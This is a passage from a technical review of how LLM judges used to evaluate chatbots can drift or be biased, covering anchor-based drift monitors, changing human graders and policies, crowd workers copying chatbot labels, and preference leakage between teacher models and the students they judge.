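The anchors therefore have to detect a change in the judge before the main alarm goes off, or no more than W answers afterwards. Li made them much too slow in one test, using 50 anchors and checking one after every 20 live answers. With a large artificial shift towards strictness in the judge and a window of 50 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. With 200 anchors and a check after every five live answers, these errors fell to 0 and 5 runs.

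Making the main alarm more sensitive can make its explanation less reliable. On the chatbot answers, with anchors at the faster rate, a stricter judge prompt was mistaken for a worse product in 7% of cases when the strong judge sampled 10% of live answers, and in 33% when it sampled 30%. With more sampling, the changed judge set off the main alarm sooner, but the anchors were no faster. A developer who adds more strong judging therefore also needs more anchor checks or a longer window. A longer window adds little cost, but it delays detection when the product really has become worse.

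### What the simulations found

Li used two datasets of 1,498 items each, both with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers rated on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Li stored the judges' scores and drew simulated streams of 1,200 items from them, with any change starting at item 300.

For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. For the prompt change, Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but used a new prompt with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. The table gives the verdicts for Li's main setup, with a guard window of 300 for the stricter prompt.

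| What changed | Chatbot answers, 60 runs | Summaries, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version only | 60 judge | 50 judge, 10 no alarm |
| Stricter judge prompt only | 57 judge, 3 product | 60 judge |
| Stricter prompt and worse product | 53 judge, 7 product | 60 judge |
| Worse product only | 41 product, 2 judge, 17 no alarm | 56 product, 2 judge, 2 no alarm |
| Nothing | 2 judge, 58 no alarm | 2 judge, 58 no alarm |

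The 60 successes in the first row come from 60 random streams that all contain the same version change, so they don't show that the monitor would detect 60 different upgrades. Two of the alarms seem to have sounded before the change. The detection rate was 97% in Li's comparison of detection methods, which apparently excluded such early alarms.

The monitor never attributed the version change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores. The result also depended on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and a check after every 20 answers, the monitor detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs. The 24 to 48 anchors that Zhang and Yang used for planned audits would probably be too few to detect a small, unannounced change this way.

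The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers live scores. Li combines the second and third rows, giving 110 correct attributions out of 120 for chatbot answers. For summaries, Li reports 240 out of 240, but the two conditions had 60 runs each, so the total should be 120 out of 120. The monitor did better on summaries because the stricter prompt lowered those scores more, by 0.10 to 0.23 depending on the criterion, which set off the anchor alarm sooner.

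Li also ran a repeated z-test, an ordinary significance test on a moving window, over the same anchor scores. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams. It reacted faster to real changes, but a developer could not have told its correct alarms from its false ones.

A fairer comparison was with the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting a sustained shift, which Li calibrated on unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8% on chatbot answers and 3% on summaries, but it detected the version change in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers and 40% on summaries. The e-process detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs, respectively, despite its theoretical loss of power.

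The monitor cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every live answer. The cheap judge accounted for 0.125 of that, the strong judge's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. The 300-answer window that gave the best attribution results raised the cost to between 0.68 and 0.71 for the chatbot runs with a stricter prompt. A version that cost 0.21 missed most cases in which the product got worse.

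Even the expensive version missed 17 of 60 such cases on chatbot answers, in runs that measured the helpfulness of creative writing. In a wider test, the monitor detected almost no declines in mathematical answers, or in complexity and verbosity on any topic. Li says these misses "fail safe" because the monitor doesn't wrongly report that the judge has changed. For users they are the more serious error, since the product has become worse and nobody gets an alarm.

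### When the anchors are silent or misleading

In 53 of the 110 correct attributions, the product had also become worse. Li's rule still returns "judge" in these cases, on the grounds that a changed judge makes the main alarm's evidence unreliable. That is a reasonable warning about the measurement, but a developer would be wrong to take it as evidence that the product was fine. It would be safer to have a single judge regrade stored answers from before and after the alarm, as after a planned upgrade.

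Errors in the human ratings have a limited effect on the alarm. The average gap is the judge's average score minus the average human rating. Because the ratings never change, they cancel when the monitor compares the current average gap with the baseline, so errors in them affect only how much individual gaps vary. These errors can still mislead a developer who uses the ratings to decide whether the new judge is better. If the raters had been too generous, a more accurate judge would look as though it had become too strict. The ratings can also go out of date if people's standards change while the judge stays the same.

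The alarm tracks averages, so it can miss a judge that starts ranking answers differently or gives nearly everything the same score, two of the failures Zhang and Yang describe. Li also averages the anchors over topics, so a judge that changed only on medical questions might barely affect the result.

False-alarm rates may be somewhat higher in live use than in Li's simulations. In the simulations, an unchanged judge always gives an anchor its stored score, so the baseline is exact. But when three real judges graded the same code again in a later study, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* by Jiapeng Li (2026), they repeated only 88% to 92% of their verdicts. A baseline from a single pass would therefore be slightly wrong, and over a long enough stream the e-process could grow from that error alone. Scoring the anchors several times before monitoring starts would reduce this error.

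*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also raises the more fundamental objection that stable anchor scores show the judge hasn't changed, but not that it is right about a new product's answers. Jiapeng Li had three fixed judges assess code from 35 configurations of a coding agent on 250 real software problems, using automated tests to establish which solutions worked. On the same problems, the judges accepted failed solutions from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. The study can't show that capability caused the difference, but an upgrade whose failures look more convincing would get a better score without any change in the judge.

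In one comparison, a new setup based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 0.4 percentage points fewer problems than the old one, a difference that chance could easily explain, but two of the three judges reported improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Anchors from the old setup would not have revealed the error. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, the judges' conclusions differed from the tests' in 11 of 60 comparisons. None of the 11 reversed a clear result, and in eight the judge reported an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm.

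GPT-6 Sol made a more serious error when it judged customer-service agents handling retail requests. Based on the final state of the database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 9 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better. This seems to be partly because Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbade but the database check ignored. The judge was partly applying a different standard, and it could have done so consistently for months without setting off an anchor alarm.

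Fresh human labels can catch this kind of mismatch. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people label about 300 new items each week, with extra weight on recent catalogue entries. The judge passes if its agreement with the majority label is no more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. A week of difficult items doesn't automatically make the judge fail, because human raters also agree less on them. The judge passed every week of a large online trial.

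However, weekly samples lack the main advantage of frozen anchors, because a fall in agreement could come from the new items, the judge or the raters. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) therefore recommends investigating both the human raters and the judge when agreement falls. People first label each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. The reviewed conversations then help renew the reference set so that it continues to resemble what users are asking.

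## Human graders and test cases that change while the judge stays fixed

A judge can come to agree less with people even when its weights and prompt stay the same. Most judges are more accurate on some kinds of case than others, so their average error depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a judge that scores conversations from 1 to 5 is off by 0.3 points on polite ones and by 1.2 on abusive ones. If the abusive share rises from 10% to 50%, the average error rises from 0.39 to 0.75 points, and frozen anchors would not reveal the change.

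Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. They tested it on FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed Gemma 4, scored streams of 500 conversation turns. To induce drift, they arranged the streams so that the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214, while the human ratings of individual turns stayed the same.

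A new mix of cases can make a fixed judge look better as well as worse. With its original prompt, GPT's average error rose from about 0.5 to 0.75 points on the streams that the researchers call Easy, and fell from about 0.85 to 0.6 on those they call Low–First. These are rough figures, calculated from the published errors and percentage improvements.

### Repairs tested on old cases

PromptOps rewrites the judge prompt to restore agreement between the judge and human graders. It compares the judge's scores with human scores as they come in. When a trigger fires, it passes recent cases to an optimiser, a program that proposes new prompts and tests them. Some optimisers rewrite the instructions or the rubric, and others add graded examples. The default trigger fired at widening intervals, so the first repair after the change came at turn 265, 51 turns late.

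Most repaired prompts easily beat the original before the change, but their advantage usually shrank immediately afterwards. By the last 83 turns, all 12 combinations of judge and optimiser typically beat the original prompt again, though most by less than before. On the Low–First streams, GPT's best final result was an average error of 0.46 points, 34% lower than with the original prompt.

Some repairs did damage in the process. The table tracks one rubric-rewriting optimiser with the GPT judge on Split, the third type of stream. The figures are medians of three runs.

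| Stage | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.36 | 55% lower |
| Just after the change | 1.10 | 78% higher |
| After the next repair | 1.33 | 106% higher |
| After the repair following that | 0.44 | 36% lower |

The first repair may have failed because of how PromptOps picks its cases. By default, it builds new prompts from the cases since the last repair and tests them on the batch before that. At turn 265, half of the cases used to build prompts and all of the test cases came from before the change, so the system was choosing a prompt for new traffic based on its performance on old traffic.

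Repairing a prompt can also break cases that the old version handled well. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that had to answer from supplied documents. The number of answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. Commey tested application prompts, not judge prompts, but a developer repairing a judge has the same reason to test every new prompt on both old and recent cases.

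Kleinkop and colleagues also tried a trigger that fired when the average error over recent turns reached a threshold. The most sensitive version, set at 0.4 points over 20 turns, reduced one optimiser's overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 and another's from 0.53 to 0.47. Since the average error was still above 0.4 after these reductions, the trigger would often have fired without any drift. Some of the gain may simply come from more frequent repairs.

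Those repairs can be expensive. In a test on streams without an abrupt change, the best optimiser for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a larger version used 26.3 million without doing any better. The human labels would probably cost more. The experiments supplied a human score for every turn immediately, and a developer who had those scores would have little need for a judge. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is sparse, late and disputed, and they do not present the system as ready for production.

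### Criteria that form during grading

People also change how they grade, although PromptOps treats their scores as a fixed target. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named one such change "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes those criteria.

In the study, nine industry practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that generates automatic checks and keeps those that best match the user's own grades. They chose criteria for judging lists of well-known people and organisations that GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted from 100 tweets, and marked lists as good or bad. They thought aloud for up to 40 minutes as they worked.

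Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

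Adding a criterion after an unforeseen failure is sensible. The proper-noun change is more worrying because the participants relaxed a rule to fit what the model usually did, and a standard adjusted this way can't show that the model falls short. But the study is small, and its participants were inventing criteria for a task someone else had set, so it doesn't show how far trained graders with a written policy would drift.

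Later work has mostly built on the idea without measuring it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs and compares outputs that received different scores to find how they differ.

### Grading the same item twice

Educational testing has dealt with this problem for longer, and calls it rater drift. An essay marker may become more severe over several days, tire during a session, or overrate average essays after a weak batch. A whole panel's standards can also shift from year to year. As with an LLM judge, average marks alone can't reveal any of this.

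Examiners can check by slipping essays they have already marked back into the pile, where they serve as an anchor set for human markers. If the repeated essays lose marks too, the marker has probably become stricter. Repeats early and late in a session can reveal fatigue, and repeats from last year can reveal changed norms. However, a marker who recognises an essay may give it the old mark and appear more consistent than they are.

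In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University each rate the same human-written research idea in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers did not know the idea would return. Test–retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. Despite its title, the study is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that the group's standard drifted. Zhang, Wang and Chen also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

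The repeated idea was still useful for comparing the two rounds. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first-round ratings and had it select AI-generated ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea's score rose by more, even though the idea had not changed. After correcting for that rise, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have helped a little or not at all.

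### Labels from people who use a chatbot

Human labels can also change when the people producing them start using language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They identified likely ChatGPT text with a specially trained classifier and checked the results against keystroke records. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, checked responses to a survey about drones for copying and pasting and for admissions of AI use.

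| Data collected | Platform | Task | Estimated LLM use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | 50 short surveys | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | 49 short surveys | 84% |

The tasks and detection methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend. On Mechanical Turk in 2025, 41% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have been behind many of the accounts. More importantly, all these studies looked at writing tasks. People who only click a rating have less to gain from a chatbot, and these figures can't show how often they use one.

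In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed LLM use, and six of them reported keeping such responses in their data without special treatment.

Labels copied from a chatbot undermine validation because they repeat the chatbot's mistakes, which the judge may share. Suppose a judge matches unaided people on 80% of items and always matches labels that workers copied from the same model. If the copied share grows from 10% to 40%, measured agreement rises from 82% to 88%, though the judge has not improved.

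Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect in an experiment with 410 annotators. Some annotators saw a model's suggested labels for excerpts from community conversations, and others worked unaided. The researchers then graded the model against each group's majority labels. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this kind of uncritical approval the rubber-stamp effect.

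Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels, so workers who copied from GPT-4 would probably make a Llama judge look better too. The labels were subjective and came from crowd workers, and experts might resist suggestions more.

Preventing LLM use doesn't guarantee good labels either. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected LLM use fell, but 29% of the responses were irrelevant or bare answers such as "yes". In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which also blocked pasting, crowd workers agreed with the study's human annotators less than LLMs did. A small group of trained graders working under supervision would be a safer reference.

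### A correct judge under a new policy

Even careful, independent graders will disagree with a judge if their instructions change. Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot accepts an answer about a risky combination of medicines if it names the risk. The pharmacists then tighten the policy to require that the answer also tell the user to consult a pharmacist or doctor first, but the judge prompt still contains the old rule.

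| What the answer does | Answers | Old policy | New policy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk and refers the user | 60 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Names the risk only | 25 | Acceptable | Dangerous | Acceptable |
| Does neither | 15 | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

The judge's agreement with the pharmacists drops from 100% to 75%, and its kappa from 1 to 0.42. It now misses 25 of the 40 dangerous answers, although it applies the rule in its prompt perfectly.

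The old rule can also hide a real improvement. If a new chatbot also refers the user in those 25 cases, the number of dangerous answers under the new policy falls from 40 to 15, but the judge reports 15 for both chatbots. Updating the judge prompt only for the new chatbot still gives 15 for both, because the old chatbot's answers were graded under the old rule. The developer has to grade both sets of answers under the new policy to see the improvement.

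The judge may also fail to follow its new instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled MT-Bench paper) reversed the meaning of rubrics for health conversations without changing the answers. The judge should have reversed its verdict on every pair, but did so on only 16.8% with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty despite manual checks. Still, a developer who edits the policy in a prompt should check the new verdicts against new human labels.

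### When to redo old labels

The pharmacists may well be right to tighten the policy. They may have learned something, and "drift" makes an improvement sound like a fault. If the developer froze the policy to keep scores comparable, it would be measuring the wrong thing. The mistake is comparing labels that people made under different rules.

Developers therefore need to redo old labels that the revision could change if they still use those labels to validate the judge, supply examples for its prompt or compare chatbots. Other labels can stay, with a note of the policy used to make them. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, similarly recommends that users record how they validated new criteria and whether old criteria still fit a new setting.

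The developer can often avoid relabelling everything. The pharmacists only added a requirement, so the 15 answers already labelled dangerous stay that way, and only the other 85 need to be checked again. When the effect of a revision is less clear, graders can start with a random sample. If they relabel 100 old items and none changes, the share of all old items that would change is probably below 3%. An error of up to 3% may be acceptable for helpfulness ratings, but it is large if only 8% of answers are dangerous.

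If graders score repeated items more harshly than before and nobody has changed the policy, the developer should ask them what they are now penalising before changing any old labels. If they can state a rule and the developer accepts it, it becomes a policy change and the old labels need checking. If they can't, the developer should redo the recent labels. In either case, graders should see old and new answers mixed in random order, without knowing which chatbot wrote them, so that any temporary strictness affects both chatbots about equally.

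## Students of GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA graded by their own teachers

A judge can stay the same and apply the right policy, yet still favour a chatbot trained on its answers. Training a student on a stronger teacher's answers is cheaper than paying people to write them, and the teacher is also an obvious choice of judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the same model, or a related one, does both jobs. The first version came out in February 2025, and a revised version was presented at ICLR in 2026.

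### When a judge counts as related

Li and colleagues define preference leakage by comparing two equally able judges that score the same student. Judge J is related to the student's teacher and judge J′ is not. Leakage occurs when that relation makes J's average score higher:

E[S_J(y)] > E[S_J′(y)]

Here y is one of the student's answers, S_J(y) is the score that J gives it, and E is the average over questions and answers. The definition also requires that the extra points come from incidental features the student picked up from its teacher, such as style or format. A gap between the two averages is easy to measure, but it is much harder to show that these features caused it, rather than a real difference in quality that only J detected.

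The teacher and judge are most closely related when they are the same model. In an inheritance relation, developers made one model by training the other further or by training on the other's outputs. The relation is loosest when the two models only belong to the same family, as when GPT-4o is the teacher and GPT-4-turbo is the judge.

### Six students from two base models

Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts, drawn at random from a public collection called UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each teacher's answers, producing six students. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They chose base models with no earlier training as chatbots because ready-made chatbots might already have learned from some other model's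 outputs.

Each comparison was between two students trained from the same base model on the same prompts, differing only in which teacher had written the answers. All three teachers judged every pair on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions whose scoring reduces the advantage of long answers.

### What a leakage score of 20% means

Let WR(i,j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. WR(i,i) is then the win rate a teacher gives its own student. The two teachers' average verdict on student i is

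AVG(i,j) = [WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)] / 2

and the preference leakage score is

PLS(i,j) = ½ × { [WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)] / AVG(i,j) + [WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)] / AVG(j,i) }

For each student, the formula measures how far the score from its own teacher exceeds the average of both teachers' scores, as a percentage of that average. It then averages the two students' results. The table shows the calculation for an invented case and a real one, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval 2.0.

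| | Invented case | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student: win rate from GPT-4o | 60% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o's student: win rate from Gemini | 40% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o's excess over the average | 10/50 = 20% | 9.15/45.95 = 19.9% |
| Gemini's student: win rate from Gemini | 60% | 63.2% |
| Gemini's student: win rate from GPT-4o | 40% | 44.9% |
| Gemini's excess over the average | 10/50 = 20% | 9.15/54.05 = 16.9% |
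| Leakage score | 20% | 18.4% |

When the students are closely matched and there are no ties, the score is roughly the sum of the two own-student win rates minus 100. In the real case, that is 55.1 + 63.2 − 100 = 18.3. The score combines both teachers' biases, so if a neutral judge would call the invented pair even, a score of 20% means that each teacher adds 10 points to its own student's win rate, not 20.

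A real difference in quality can't produce a positive leakage score by itself, because both judges see the same answers. Gemini's student may well be the better one in the real case, but it would be better whichever teacher was judging. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested a more obvious measure, which compares how much each judge favors its own model family with how much it favors the others. The result correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers. Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, as the leakage score does, removed this problem.

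### A large effect in some pairs and none in others

| Base model | Teachers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
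| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage exists in most pairs. The four large averages all involve Gemini, though, so from this table alone the effect could be peculiar to one judge. An additional experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes that less likely. The Claude and GPT-4o pair averaged 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students. The Claude and LLaMA pair was near zero, at −3.5% and 0.9%.

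LLaMA may be a less partial judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But a leakage score near zero doesn't show that two judges are fair, because it measures only differences between them. GPT-4o and LLaMA could both favour the two students over a model trained on human writing, and this shared bias would not show up in the score.

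The positive scores are too large to be explained by the choice of benchmark questions. When the researchers resampled the 500 Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, all four scores involving Gemini were clearly above zero. But the same test gives 7.4% for the Mistral students of LLaMA and Gemini, well below the 13.1% in the main results for what should be the same comparison. Resampling questions also doesn't measure how much a score would change if the researchers retrained the students.

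The wording of the judge prompt also affected the scores. With a rewritten prompt, the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval scores for all three pairs of teachers moved by less than three points. Qwen-3-8B students of GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 32.1% in Chinese, compared with 25.7% in English. The exact percentages therefore depend on the set-up, but the effect isn't limited to one prompt or language.

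### Relatives, mixtures and smaller students

To save money, the researchers ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They first tested judges that were less closely related to the teacher.

| Relation | Wrote the training answers | Judged the students | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | The same two | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | Students of those two | The same two | 19.3% |
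| Inheritance, new prompts | Students of those two | The same two | 22.3% |
| Family, same series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Family, different series | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a student of GPT-4o wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model, and GPT-4o then judged that second-generation student. The bias hardly faded, and on AlpacaEval 2.0 with new prompts it was larger than for direct students, at 26.3% compared with 18.4%. A model trained on an open model's outputs may therefore pick up the style of an earlier teacher without its developer knowing.

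The inheritance test covers only teachers that descend from the judge. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which judges trained on a stronger model's evaluations come to favour that model's answers.

The low scores for family members are harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges. Inconsistent verdicts lower the leakage score however the models are related. If coin tosses replaced half the verdicts in the invented case, each teacher would give its student 55% of wins, and the score would fall from 20% to 10%. Some of the drop to 2.8% may come from this noise rather than from the models being less closely related.

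The average score depended heavily on how the student learned from the teacher. The 23.6% is for fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The score was 5.2% for preference training, where the teacher only chose the better of two existing answers to each prompt and the student learned from those choices. It was −2.7% when the researchers put four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt without training on them.

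Preference training conveys the teacher's preferences more directly than fine-tuning does, so its low score suggests that most of the leakage comes through the teacher's prose. The score may also be low because preference training changed the student less.

Real training sets usually mix several sources. The researchers kept the total at 30,000 answers but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them from the teacher. The rest came from humans or from various other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared, so even a modest amount of text from the judge is worth recording.

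Smaller students tended to have higher scores, but not consistently. Among LLaMA-3 students, the average fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen-2.5 students, the score peaked at 35.4% at 3 billion, compared with 31.1% at half a billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as format, whereas large models memorise more specific content. That would make preference leakage worst in small models and test-set contamination worst in large ones. However, they also write in an appendix that more powerful students show greater leakage, so the relation with size is doubtful.

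### Style the judge does not recognise

Judges may give their own students higher scores because they recognise their answers. The researchers asked each judge whether its student had written a given answer and, separately, which of two answers came from its student. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, while guessing between two options would give about 50%. LLaMA's 30% came from the test with pairs and is too low for simple guessing, but unusable replies may have counted as errors.

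The students' answers nevertheless contain traces of their teachers. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell which of three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. BERT had an advantage over the judges because it learned from labelled examples and they had none. Still, a developer can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether it recognises the chatbot.

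To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers before they were judged. Each rewrite was supposed to keep the meaning and remove one kind of feature. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers shown to the judges | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
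| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style almost halved the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair but lowered it by only about a fifth for the LLaMA and Gemini pair. This supports the idea that surface features account for part of the bias. But the same third model rewrites both answers, which probably makes them more alike and leaves judges less to disagree about. A placebo rewrite, like the useless facts that Zhang and Yang gave their judges, would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewriting itself.

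A judge could prefer answers in a familiar style without recognizing where they came from. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to its judge. On average, tokens in answers from the judge's own model family were about twice as probable as tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated same-family preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, and the study included no students, but answers from a model trained on a judge's prose would probably also be more predictable to that judge.

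A teacher may also favor a student that makes the same mistakes it does. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions with known answers and measured how often two models failed the same questions or chose the same wrong option, after allowing for difficulty. On a separate set of questions, judges were more likely to over-endorse models whose errors resembled their own, with correlations of about 0.5. A student may copy its teacher's misconceptions along with its style, and the teacher would be unlikely to catch them. In medical advice, this would be worse than a bias toward certain formatting, and rewriting the answers would not remove it.

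Scores in the leakage experiments also varied by type of question. They were lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher for writing and programming. A judge's own preferences can affect its grades more when several answers are acceptable, as with much advice.

### Which teacher is right?

A positive leakage score shows that each of two judges rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. In the invented case, GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, so the score is 20% regardless of how people would have judged the same answers.

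| Win rate people would give GPT-4o's student | GPT-4o's verdict | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Correct | 20 points too low |
| 50% | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 40% | 20 points too high | Correct |
| 70% | 10 points too low | 30 points too low |

In the last row, GPT-4o underrates its own student, yet the pair still has a positive score. The disagreement might also reflect legitimate differences in standards. If GPT-4o writes answers with clear headings, teaches its student to do the same and rewards headings as a judge, this preference is leakage only if headings don't make the answers better for users.

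Li and colleagues had three human annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and took the majority view. Measured against these labels, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA. This ranking fits the pattern of scores and is better evidence of actual error than the scores are. But a win rate based on 100 questions is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points, which is as large as the bias each teacher would need to produce a score of 20%.

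Adding a judge that supplied training data to neither model being compared would help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, checks whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude-generated data. It counts a difference between the judge and a control judge as bias only if the difference is in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excludes zero. In the leakage experiments, the third teacher could have served as a rough control because it had judged the same pairs, but the formula does not use its verdicts.

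Later research has mostly examined related effects rather than repeating the student experiment. The strongest challenge concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which a judge had picked its own wrong or inferior answer and replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from another model. The judges often picked the replacement too, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Much of the apparent favouritism was difficulty in judging questions that the judge itself had got wrong.

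That objection doesn't apply directly to preference leakage, because judges that are merely unsure would give more even verdicts, which lowers the leakage score. Roytburg and colleagues also did not test students. But their result is a reason to want the same kind of control here, with human labels and an equally good answer from another teacher's student.

The judges in the leakage experiments are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Recent evidence from a related setting suggests that it still matters which model generates the data. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks judges on conversations written by a language model. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among 21 judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

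### Four places on a leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench have all used GPT-4 to judge models trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The conditions for leakage are therefore common on public leaderboards, but its practical effect is much less certain.

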